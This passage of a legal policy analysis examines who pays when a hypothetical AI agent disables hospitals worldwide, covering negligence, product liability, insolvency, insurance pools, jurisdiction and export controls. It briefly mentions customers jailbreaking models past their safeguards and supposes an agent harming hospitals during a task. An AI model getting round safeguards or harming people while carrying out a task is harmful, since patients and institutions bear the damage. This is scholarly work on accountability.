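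The victim must then show that the careless part of the developer's conduct caused the harm. Suppose the developer skipped a month of testing. It could argue that the tests would have found nothing, and the victim may be unable to prove otherwise because nobody can trace the model's decision through billions of numbers. Weil treats this as a reason to drop the fault requirement. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the rules of proof when the carelessness is clear. In a 1998 drug overdose case, for example, a federal appeals court held that if an act was wrongful because it raised the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happened, a jury could infer that the act caused it.

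This leniency would not help a victim who cannot show which model was involved. A developer that sells access over the internet usually has logs of what its model did, but one that publishes the weights for anyone to download does not. The riskier way of releasing a model may therefore also leave less evidence.

### A customer's misuse

In version A, the developer would argue that the customer's crime broke the chain of causation. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers this defence in cases where users "jailbreak" a model, tricking it into ignoring its safeguards. It concludes that the defence should cover only sophisticated jailbreaks, because otherwise a developer could install weak safeguards and blame whoever got past them.

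American courts mainly ask whether the misuse was foreseeable. Large developers have publicly promised to guard against severe misuse, so they would struggle to argue that a cyberattack was unforeseeable. But courts do not hold companies liable for every foreseeable crime or accident. For instance, they have ruled that car dealers have no duty to find out whether their customers have valid driving licences.

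Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a digital wallet and empty it. Almost nobody would want the developer to pay for that. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher, has argued that only specific applications should create liability, not the underlying models. Ramakrishnan considers this blanket exemption indefensible. In version A, the developer's liability would probably depend on how it screened the customer and whether it ignored obvious signs of an attack. The customer would also be liable, but could seldom pay much.

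### Whether a model is a product

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries from defective products, sometimes without proof that anyone was careless. No American state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service. In a 2025 ruling on whether *Garcia v. Character Technologies* could proceed, a federal court in Florida held that a chatbot was a product. The parties later agreed to settle, so no appeals court will review that ruling. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence judges, has started a project on civil liability for AI (ALI Adviser, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*).

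Applying product liability to AI models would help victims less than it might seem. In practice, several tests for defective design are close to negligence. Product liability also requires that someone sold or distributed the product, so it would not cover harm a model caused while its developer was using it internally, or harm caused by a stolen copy.

The European Union's product liability law, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), defines software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). Since developers update their models often, many existing systems could soon come under the new rules.

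The directive removes several obstacles that American claimants face. The victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. Once the victim has made a plausible case, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if the developer refuses. It also presumes one if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the victim has shown to be likely, though the developer may rebut the presumption. A third party's wrongdoing does not reduce what the developer owes the victim, so in version A the customer's crime would not reduce the developer's liability if the model was also defective. Neither a contract nor national law may cap that liability.

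Developers can still escape liability in some cases, for example by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect while the product was under their control. They will probably try this defence often, because researchers do not understand well why models behave as they do.

The larger gap is that the directive compensates only natural persons, for death and personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for professional purposes, and loss of data not used for professional purposes. An injured patient in Germany could use it, but the hospital would have to rely on ordinary German law to claim for its own ruined systems. Most of the $80 billion in foreign losses in the test accident would fall outside the directive, even if all of those losses arose in the EU.

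### What a court award is worth

The developer has at most $42 billion to pay claims, so the victims as a group can recover no more than that, however courts rule. If courts awarded the full $200 billion, claimants would collect 21 cents on the dollar. If courts rejected most of the financial losses and awarded only $60 billion, the successful claimants would collect 70 cents on the dollar and the others would collect nothing.

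The higher price that investors had recently put on the company would not help the claimants. That price depended on customers, on researchers staying and on governments allowing the company to keep selling, and a court cannot seize any of these. It can seize cash, equipment, buildings and model weights, but the model that disabled the hospitals may have no buyer, and the developer may only be renting its computers. Lenders with security over particular assets get paid before the claimants, and so do the lawyers and administrators who run the bankruptcy. The claimants could therefore recover at most $42 billion.

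Character.AI, whose app lets people talk to invented characters, is a small-scale example of a company that went bankrupt while facing claims for harm. It is not a frontier AI developer, and legal claims were only part of its trouble. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). In 2024, Megan Garcia sued the company, Google and Google's parent Alphabet after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. Her suit, which led to the *Garcia* ruling, alleged that Character.AI had failed to alert her or offer help when he told a chatbot about suicidal thoughts. Other families also sued. Kentucky and Pennsylvania brought their own cases, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

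In October 2026 Character.AI filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which allows a business to keep running under court supervision while it reorganises or finds a buyer. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company estimated its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million each, and was losing $8 million to $9 million a month on computing and staff. In January, Character.AI and Google had agreed in principle to settle five of the families' cases. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, citing Reuters, says that these settlements were neither final nor paid when the company filed, so the families may have to wait for payment alongside its other creditors.

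Character.AI had already lost much of its value. In 2024 Google licensed the company's technology and rehired its founders. Disney later hired Character.AI's chief executive and several technical staff, and agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to the company's intellectual property. In early December Character.AI announced that, subject to court approval, a buyer had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, about 3 percent of the company's 2023 valuation. The families may still recover more than these figures suggest, because bankruptcy does not by itself end their claims against Google, which can easily pay.

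### Reaching a parent company

The developer in the test accident is not part of a corporate group, but many companies are. A parent company is ordinarily just a shareholder of its subsidiary, so limited liability protects it too. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court called this a deeply ingrained principle of corporate law and explained the two ways around it. Claimants would have to use one of them to hold an AI developer's parent company liable.

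One way to hold shareholders liable is to pierce the corporate veil. State tests differ, but a claimant usually has to show that the parent treated the subsidiary as an extension of itself, for instance by mixing their money or leaving it with far too little capital, and that treating the two as separate would allow a fraud or an injustice. Damage that exceeds the company's assets is not enough to meet this test. Courts have pierced the veil mostly against individuals and parent companies that own small private firms. The ordinary shareholders of a listed developer are very unlikely to be held liable this way.

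The other way is to show that the parent itself did something wrong. If its own staff ran the safety tests or ordered the release, it is liable for any negligence of its own, and the veil is irrelevant. English law works similarly. In *Vedanta v Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let Zambian villagers proceed with a claim against a British parent company over pollution from its subsidiary's mine, partly because the parent had publicly taken responsibility for environmental standards across the group.

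This approach can also be used against a business partner. In a suit over a killing by a ChatGPT user, the plaintiffs allege that Microsoft approved the release of OpenAI's model through a joint safety board, knowing that testing had been cut short. The allegation is unproven, but if the claim succeeded, Microsoft, a far richer company than OpenAI, would be liable for its own conduct.

The results would differ by developer. Google sells access to its own models, so a claimant could sue it directly without piercing the corporate veil. Alphabet made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, so the test accident would hurt it badly but might not bankrupt it. If SpaceX keeps xAI in a separate subsidiary, claimants could not reach SpaceX's rockets and satellites unless SpaceX itself took part in the wrong. The OpenAI Foundation, which several injury suits already name as a defendant, could be liable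 if its safety committee handled a release carelessly. This is awkward because a parent that supervises its subsidiary closely takes on more legal risk than one that does not. If most of the foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, it could not pay much anyway, because the shares would fall with the company.

A corporate group could exploit these rules by selling its riskiest services through a subsidiary with few assets. Courts can undo transfers made to cheat creditors and may hold the owners of a sham company liable for its debts, but a subsidiary that was modestly funded from the start and properly run would often shield the rest of the group from liability. Requiring companies to hold insurance or capital in advance would address this problem more reliably than litigation afterwards.

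### What PBC status changes for victims

PBC status changes almost nothing for outside victims. A PBC owes the same duty of care as any other company, its shareholders have the same limited liability, and its creditors can claim the same assets. Victims also cannot enforce the balancing duty, since only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over it.

Before an accident, a PBC's board has more freedom to openly buy more insurance than shareholders would like, or to set aside money for compensation the law does not require. That freedom helps little after an accident as large as this one, because a bankrupt company has to pay its creditors in the order the law sets. A PBC's public statements about safety could help a claimant show that the company knew of a danger, but so could an ordinary company's.

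### The judgment-proof problem

Limited assets also affect how careful a company is beforehand, because a company that cannot pay more than it owns has no financial reason to care about harm beyond that amount. The economist Steven Shavell called this "the judgment proof problem" in a 1986 paper. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the same problem among startups that sell AI legal help, whose potential liabilities far exceed their funds.

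Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety regimes with different costs. The table adds what each choice means for the developer if it must pay whenever the accident happens, up to the full value of its assets.

| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of the accident | Expected harm | Developer's expected payment |
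|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive regime has by far the lowest total cost when all the harm is counted, at $400 million against about $2 billion for the basic one. But the developer pays for only part of the harm. It would pay a total of $60 million under the basic regime, $75 million under the advanced one and $205 million under the comprehensive one, so a company that thought only about money would choose the basic regime.

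Ramakrishnan uses the example to defend negligence against strict liability, which makes the developer pay whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing. If courts treated the advanced regime as reasonable care, adopting it would remove the liability and cost $50 million, less than the $60 million the developer would otherwise face. He writes that negligence gives a significant incentive to adopt both of the stronger regimes, but on his figures the incentive is large enough only for the advanced one. If courts held that reasonable care required the comprehensive regime, the developer would save $140 million by choosing the basic one and accepting that it would lose any lawsuit.

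Real developers have more to lose than creditors could collect. If investors valued the company in the test accident at $500 billion a week earlier, its owners would lose nearly all of that, and fear of this loss should make them more careful than the prospect of losing $40 billion would. Some of this fear would exist without tort law, because customers would leave anyway. The fear also stops growing once an accident is big enough to destroy the company. A developer that could survive a $20 billion accident has a financial reason to prevent one, but if a $200 billion accident would destroy it, it has no further financial reason to prefer that to a $2 trillion accident.

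### Strict liability

American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives the examples of blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. He wants courts or legislatures to treat the training and release of unpredictable, advanced AI systems the same way. Victims would no longer have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take, and developers would have to account for the danger of releasing a model at all. Economists often illustrate the second advantage with driving. In negligence cases, courts consider whether a driver drove carefully, but hardly ever whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians.

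Existing doctrine makes it hard to hold AI developers strictly liable for abnormally dangerous activities. Courts have generally imposed this liability on users of dangerous things, such as guns, and refused to extend it to sellers. Under an influential summary of American law, an activity in common use cannot qualify. Weil thinks training frontier models is clearly uncommon because it takes enormous computing power, but Ramakrishnan expects dangerous capabilities to spread to many developers soon. A legislature could override both limits.

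Ramakrishnan's main objection to making developers pay the full cost of harm is that they do not capture all the benefits of their models. If a developer had to pay whenever someone harmed themselves using its model's answers about safe doses of a common medicine, it would make the model refuse such questions far too often. Weil replies that governments should subsidise the beneficial kinds of AI and leave the full cost of harm on developers. Ramakrishnan responds that a general subsidy would not change a developer's decision about any particular answer. Only a subsidy for particular capabilities in particular circumstances would, and he thinks that legislatures are unlikely to enact one and that running it would take great expertise.

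He has a good point about medicine and programming lessons, but it is weaker for an agent that disables hospitals, because society gains little from giving an unsupervised customer that ability. For a disaster on this scale, the insolvency problem is more serious. Strict liability would make it easier for the victims to win, but it would not increase the $42 billion, and it might weaken the incentive to take expensive precautions.

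Some critics object to liability more broadly. Kevin Frazier argues that differing state rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage small developers, and favours a federal moratorium. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, answers that a moratorium would leave a regulatory vacuum. Ramakrishnan worries that lawsuits discourage developers from looking for dangers, since a test result showing they knew of a risk is the best evidence a claimant could have. He therefore wants regulators or neutral experts to check models before release. He and two co-authors had earlier described tort law as a gap-filler until such regulation arrives. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects that secondary role for tort law. Weil and Ramakrishnan are closer on the test accident, because Weil also accepts that ordinary damages cannot deal with harm too large for anyone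 to pay.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes making companies pay for the largest risks before the harm occurs. Courts already award punitive damages, an extra sum on top of compensation, against defendants who acted maliciously or recklessly. He would let courts award them even without malice or recklessness, after a small accident that exposed a risk of an uninsurable one. Suppose an AI agent causes $5 million of harm to one clinic, and the evidence shows that releasing it had created a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $200 billion disaster. The expected cost of that disaster was $200 million, so a court could add up to $200 million to the award. A company with $40 billion could pay that but could not pay a $200 billion judgment, so only the smaller penalty is a credible threat.

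Weil thinks courts have the power to make this change themselves, but that legislation is more likely. There is no precedent for basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards above nine times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution, and the award in this example would be 40 times. Courts would have to estimate the probability of unprecedented events, and the two sides' experts could differ by a factor of a thousand.

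Replying to readers, Weil accepted two further limits. First, developers might learn to prevent small accidents without making large ones less likely, so he would tie the award to how far the precautions that prevent the small harm would also prevent the large one. Second, the method would not work well if the company's decision-makers expected few near misses. This seems serious for version B, since a model capable of disabling thousands of hospitals might do so with little warning.

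### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to buy liability insurance in proportion to how dangerous their models' capabilities might be. A developer could not train or release a model until an insurer agreed to cover it at a price the developer could afford, so the decision would also depend on a more cautious party. The insurer would want to see test results and could charge less to companies with better safeguards. The requirement would work even if the developer's managers underrated the danger.

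An insurer, however, has reason to prevent losses only up to its policy limit, and limits are low compared with the harm in question. American reactor owners must carry the most liability insurance they can buy, which is $500 million for each site. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus of a catastrophic AI incident that insurance would not cover, International Business Times reported. Requiring $200 billion of cover by law would amount to a ban on frontier development, while requiring $2 billion would not change the outcome of the test accident.

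Insurers seem willing to cover smaller harms. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) reports that brokers generally expect existing policies to cover most or all of the AI losses seen so far. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that people should insure themselves against unexpected AI harm, as they do against medical bills, because this is more efficient than making developers pay regardless of fault. Such insurance would get money to a hospital faster than a lawsuit would. It would make the developer more careful only if the hospital's insurer could recover its payments from the developer, which again depends on the developer's assets.

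### An industry pool

The United States dealt with a similar problem in the 1950s, when private companies would not build nuclear reactors if one accident could ruin them, and insurers would not cover the whole risk. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 and has since extended it to the end of 2065. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes a system with two layers. The reactor owner's insurance pays the first $500 million of harm to the public. After that, every owner of a large reactor in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each reactor. With 95 reactors in the pool and a possible 5 percent surcharge, the two layers together provide up to about $16.3 billion for one accident.

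Reactor owners pay their contributions only after an accident, in instalments of no more than $24.7 million a year per reactor, so paying in full takes more than six years. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Title 10* requires each owner to show that it can pay, for example with a letter of credit or sufficient cash flow. If an owner does not pay, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may pay on its behalf, take a claim over its property and suspend its licence.

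In return, reactor owners' liability is capped at the total in the pool. Owners must accept all liability for harm to the public up to that cap, so victims need not work out which supplier was at fault. After a severe release, owners also give up most legal defences. If the harm exceeds the cap, Congress decides whether to provide more.

Supporters say victims get a secure source of money sooner than through ordinary lawsuits. The worst American accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, supports their claim about speed. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (2025), insurers advanced living expenses to evacuated families, and the pools eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The claims never reached the second layer. Critics call the cap a subsidy, because owners avoid paying for the worst accidents and buy less insurance than they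 otherwise would. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, caused more than $90 billion of damage to the public and required Japanese government money. The American cap for three reactors at one site would be $47.8 billion.

Copying these figures for AI would make the victims of the test accident worse off. A $16.3 billion pool would cover 8 percent of their losses, compared with up to 21 percent in an ordinary bankruptcy, and the cap would let the developer keep most of its $40 billion. A sensible version would make the company that caused the accident pay everything it has before the others contribute. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* supports another feature of the nuclear system, strict and limited liability that falls on the developer alone, but only for a narrow set of catastrophic accidents.

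The small number of members is a harder problem. Nuclear power spreads the cost over 95 reactors, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. If the responsible company paid $42 billion of the $200 billion, five others would each owe $31.6 billion, nearly all of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026. Spread over ten years, that would be about $3.2 billion a year each, which the largest could probably manage. But governments might restrict all frontier models after such an accident, and the other members would then lose their income when their payments were due.

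A pool in which developers pay for each other's accidents could make the industry safer, because each would have a reason to inspect the others' safety work and to refuse to share a pool with a reckless rival. But inspections might give competitors access to trade secrets, or a pretext to keep new companies out, so a regulator would probably have to run them.

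## Which governments and courts can reach a company

A company's founders choose the state or country whose law creates it, and its directors and shareholders can later move the company to another. The law of the chosen place mainly governs disputes inside the company. Safety rules and accident claims mostly depend on where a developer sells its services or where the harm happens, so a developer with customers worldwide has to deal with many governments and courts at once. Their power to make it comply depends largely on what it owns or earns in their territory.

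### What the state of incorporation governs

American courts apply the law of the state of incorporation to a company's internal affairs, meaning the relations among its shareholders, directors and officers. A California judge would therefore use Delaware law to decide whether the directors of OpenAI, a Delaware corporation, had breached their duties to shareholders. The rule spares directors from following fifty versions of the same duty. But if a state wrote strict safety duties into its corporate law, companies could avoid them by reincorporating elsewhere.

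A state can regulate a company's dealings with outsiders even if the company is incorporated elsewhere. For example, xAI's data centres in Tennessee must meet that state's pollution rules. A state can also set conditions on goods from other states. In 2023 the US Supreme Court upheld a Californian ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although farmers in other states raised almost all of the pigs. California's 2025 frontier AI law likewise applies to developers based on what they build and earn, regardless of where they incorporated.

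SpaceX, which now owns xAI, shows what a company can gain by moving. In January 2024 a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package at Tesla, worth about $56 billion, in a suit by a shareholder who had owned nine shares. SpaceX had no part in the case, but Musk moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas the next month. Delaware's Supreme Court later reinstated the package, as Herbst-Bayliss reported for Reuters, but SpaceX stayed in Texas.

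A 2025 Texas statute introduced presumptions in favour of directors and narrower rights to inspect company records, among other changes, according to Truth on the Market's *SpaceX and the New Geography of Corporate Governance* (2026). A company can also require shareholders to own up to 3 percent of its stock before they sue on its behalf. SpaceX adopted the full 3 percent, worth roughly $37 billion at the company's own valuation, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. The shareholder with nine Tesla shares could not have met that threshold, and neither could most pension funds. Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX becomes the first major IPO issuer* (2026) reports that SpaceX's bylaws also waive jury trials and bar class actions, whether a dispute goes to the Texas Business Court, arbitration or another court.

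These protections matter for safety because shareholders can sometimes sue directors for ignoring a danger central to the business. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, a Delaware court allowed such a claim to proceed, and the directors' insurers paid $237.5 million to settle it. The money went to Boeing, not to the passengers' families, but the prospect of such a suit gives a board a reason to ask about test results. The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX-xAI Merger* (2026) argues that boards in Texas should still monitor core risks, even though Texas has not adopted standards identical to Delaware's. But very few SpaceX shareholders own enough shares to sue.

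The Star's *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026) reports that when SpaceX merged with xAI in February 2026, Musk kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary so that its debts and legal liabilities stay separate from SpaceX's. This shields SpaceX's assets from claims by people whom xAI harms, whereas Texas law shields SpaceX's directors from claims by their shareholders. Lawyers told Reuters that the subsidiary structure is common, and a Delaware parent could have used it just as easily.

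### Suing an out-of-state or foreign developer in the United States

A court also needs authority over the particular defendant, which American lawyers call personal jurisdiction. The Constitution's guarantee of due process limits this authority. A company is "at home" in the state where it is incorporated and the state where it has its head office, and courts there can hear any claim against it about conduct anywhere. For OpenAI and Anthropic, those states are Delaware and California. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1* (2026) lists Texas for both, so the company's move left only one state where anyone can sue it over conduct anywhere.

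Courts in other states can hear a claim only if the company deliberately did business there and the claim relates to that business. In *Ford v. Montana* (2021), the Supreme Court let a suit over a car crash continue in Montana, although Ford had first sold the car in another state, because Ford advertised, sold and repaired the same model in Montana. By analogy, an Ohio hospital could probably sue in Ohio over the test accident even if the customer running the agent was in Oregon, provided the developer also sold that agent to Ohio businesses. A hospital from Maine could not simply join the Ohio case, because its losses are unrelated to Ohio. A single case for all the American victims would therefore most likely be in the developer's home state.

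Foreign developers are harder to sue. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court would not let a worker injured by a machine in New Jersey sue its English manufacturer there, because the company had sold through an American distributor without aiming at New Jersey in particular. A Chinese developer that sells subscriptions to thousands of people in New Jersey has aimed at the state much more clearly. One that only posts its weights online for anyone to download probably has not, and perhaps no American court could hear a victim's claim against it. Federal courts can sometimes combine a foreign company's contacts with the whole country, but only for claims under federal law, and accident claims mostly arise under state law.

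States can widen their courts' reach to some extent. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a Pennsylvania law under which a company that registers to do business in the state consents to be sued there on any subject. Few states have such a law, and these laws do not apply to a foreign developer that never registers.

### The EU's reach over foreign providers

The EU's AI Act can apply to companies based outside the EU. Article 2 covers any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is established. It also covers providers and users of AI systems who are outside the EU if the system's output is used inside it. An American firm that sorts job applications in Ohio for a client in Spain could therefore come under the Act.

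Article 54 of the EU AI Act, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before offering a general-purpose model there. The representative keeps the technical documents and responds to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. Providers of open-source models need no representative unless the model falls into the Act's "systemic risk" category. The requirement gives regulators a contact in the EU but does not give them access to the provider's money, since the representative could be a law firm with few assets.

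The Commission gained its enforcement powers over model providers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the EU market, and fine a provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three percent of Anthropic's $33.2 billion revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $1 billion.

Later that month the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set about safety and security, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, and another sent to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data. If a provider answers inadequately, the Office may evaluate its model.

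American courts do not ordinarily enforce another government's fines, so the European Commission relies on a provider's European bank accounts and its wish to keep European customers. Those should be enough to make OpenAI, Google or Anthropic pay. A developer that earns nothing in Europe can ignore a fine, but it cannot easily keep serving Europeans if the Commission orders its model off the market.

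A developer's home government may also object to a foreign investigation. In August 2026 China's justice ministry declared that EU investigators had exercised improper jurisdiction over Chinese entities in a subsidy inquiry into the retailer JD.com, according to a Shenzhen trade bulletin, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026). China could object in the same way to an investigation of a Chinese AI developer, which might then have to choose which government to disobey.

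### Export controls

A developer's own government can often control foreign customers' access to its models better than the customers' governments can, by giving orders to the developer. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein writes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the company could not reliably sort users by nationality.

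The order's legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein considers model weights a good fit for export law, because they are the technology itself and sending them abroad resembles sending a blueprint. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it, so the order could reach Anthropic's foreign employees. But a customer who uses a model over the internet never receives the weights, and export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of American software. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that they did not already cover it. The government could argue that particular answers, such as working attack code, are controlled technology. An essay in the Harvard Law Review objects that the order covered the models as a whole and identified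 no such answers.

The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, before any court had ruled on whether the government had the power to issue it. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and to work with the government on releasing future models. The government therefore gained continuing influence over a private company's releases by using a legal power it may not have had.

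The United States also regulates computing abroad through its controls on chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule, in effect since 19 November 2026, that requires a licence when a foreign data centre uses advanced American-controlled chips to provide large amounts of computing to companies with headquarters or ultimate parents in China and certain other countries. The rule binds the data centre's operator even if the operator is not American. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) doubts that the Commerce Department has clear authority for the whole rule, because the department had earlier advised that renting out computing power was not an export and had supported a bill on the subject that had not passed.

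China's proposed rules are more explicit. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export-control list. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) explains that exporters would need a licence to send abroad the weights, source code or design of a model that meets any of three tests: at least 10^26 operations in training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on certain measures. Selling access through an app or online interface would be exempt, as would technology already public through open-source release, but installing the model on infrastructure abroad would count as an export.

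The controls were still a proposal on 3 December, when Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) appeared. But a duty to register exports of the listed technologies applied immediately. The duty covers transfers of ownership, licences for use abroad, and deals that put technology in China under a foreign owner's control.

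A company probably could not avoid these rules by moving abroad. Manus, a Chinese startup that makes AI agents, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. Chinese authorities reviewed the deal and had it reversed. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the October announcement turns that case into a general rule. SpaceX could leave Delaware's corporate law because American states accept each other's charters, but a government that regards a technology as its own has no reason to give up control of it when the company moves to another country.

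### Collecting a judgment

To collect a judgment abroad, the winner must ask the courts there to enforce it. Most American states have adopted a uniform law that generally requires judges to recognise foreign money judgments. Judges refuse if the foreign courts were systematically unfair, if the defendant had no proper notice, or if the foreign court lacked personal jurisdiction by standards similar to the American ones. They may also refuse because of fraud or conflict with public policy. Chinese courts have enforced a few American judgments since 2017, so an American victim of a Chinese developer might also be able to collect in China, though this is much less certain.

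Chevron's dispute with Ecuadorian villagers shows how hard it can be to collect a judgment from a company with few assets in the country that issued it. The villagers first sued Texaco, which Chevron later bought, in New York over oil pollution in the Amazon. The American courts dismissed the case at Texaco's request because they thought it belonged in Ecuador. An Ecuadorian court then ordered Chevron to pay what became $9.5 billion, but Chevron had almost nothing there. In 2014 an American judge found that the villagers' lawyers had won by fraud and barred them from collecting in the United States. Canadian courts would not let the villagers take the property of Chevron's Canadian subsidiary, because the subsidiary was a separate company. A judgment won without fraud would have had a much better chance in New York, but the villagers would still have needed courts outside Ecuador to collect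 it.

Courts do not always respect the separation between companies. During a dispute with X, Musk's social network, Brazil's Supreme Court froze the local assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, although SpaceX and X were then separate companies. Washington Technology's *SpaceX’s biggest risk factor might be Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Brazil eventually took $3.3 million from the two companies to cover X's fines, and that SpaceX warned investors of further seizures "whether or not consistent with local and international law". A subsidiary that protects SpaceX from xAI's creditors in Texas might therefore not protect it in Brazil.

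### Selling access, building abroad and publishing weights

A developer that sells access from its home country keeps its model and computers outside foreign control. Foreign governments can still block the service, and their courts can seize money that local customers owe the developer. Its home government can switch the model off worldwide, as happened to Anthropic in June.

Data centres abroad give the host country more power over a developer, because officials could close the buildings, take the machines or demand the copy of the weights stored there. The home government may treat the installation as an export. China proposes to do so, though The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* reports that automatic licences might be available where the Chinese provider owns the infrastructure. A court can have the equipment sold to compensate victims only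 if the developer owns it, and many developers rent theirs from cloud companies.

Published weights are the hardest to control. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the Chinese developer DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data, after the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people in Italy could still download the weights and run the model themselves. China's proposed exemption for technology that is already public reflects the same problem, since a licence achieves nothing once anybody can copy the file. Under the exemption, a company would need permission to send its weights privately to one foreign customer, but not to export a model it had already published. ChinaTalk expects this to encourage developers to release large models quickly, before the rule is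 final.

| | Sells access from home | Also has data centres abroad | Publishes its weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power of a foreign government | Block the service, fine the developer | Also close the site and seize equipment | Act against local users and hosting sites |
| Power of the home government | Stop access everywhere | Stop access, unless the host country keeps the site running | Very little after publication |
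| What foreign victims could seize locally | Bank balances and unpaid bills | Also any equipment the developer owns | Probably nothing |

### The $80 billion of foreign losses

A German hospital whose systems the agent disabled in the test accident could sue in Germany, because German courts can hear claims over harm that occurs there. Under EU rules, those courts would normally apply German law. Most other countries have some version of both rules. German tort law, like American negligence law, generally does not compensate purely financial loss, so the hospital would have a better chance of being compensated for its ruined systems than a shop would for lost sales.

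The hospital could instead sue in the developer's home state, where personal jurisdiction is certain and most of the assets are. The developer might ask the judge to dismiss the case in favour of German courts, as American judges may do when another country's courts are clearly more suitable. A New York judge did this with victims' claims from the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. The leak was at a plant run by a subsidiary of Union Carbide, an American chemical company, which settled the claims in India for $470 million in 1989. The case for dismissal is weaker in the test accident because the developer trained, tested and released the model in the United States. Even if the judge kept the case, they might apply German law because the injury happened in Germany. The hospital could then find it easier to collect a judgment but not receive damages under American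 law.

Foreign victims would recover little by seizing the developer's assets in their own countries. If $2 billion of its $40 billion were abroad and they took all of it, they would recover 2.5 cents for each dollar they lost.

The rest would come through bankruptcy. Once the developer files for Chapter 11, American law stops most suits against it and claims authority over its property worldwide. A German hospital with nothing in the United States could disregard an American judge's order, but many countries' courts would recognise the bankruptcy, sometimes while opening a separate case for the local assets. Foreign victims can file claims in the American case and rank equally with American victims with the same kind of claim. A creditor who has already received something in a foreign insolvency case must wait for further payment until the others have received the same share.

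Foreign and American victims would therefore compete for the same $42 billion. If courts allowed every claim in full, foreign victims would collect about $16.8 billion, or 21 percent of their $80 billion in claims. If foreign law excluded half of those claims and American law allowed all $120 billion of the American ones, valid claims would total $160 billion, and foreign victims would collect $10.5 billion and Americans $31.5 billion. The law that applied to each injury would matter more to foreign victims than which court heard their claims first.

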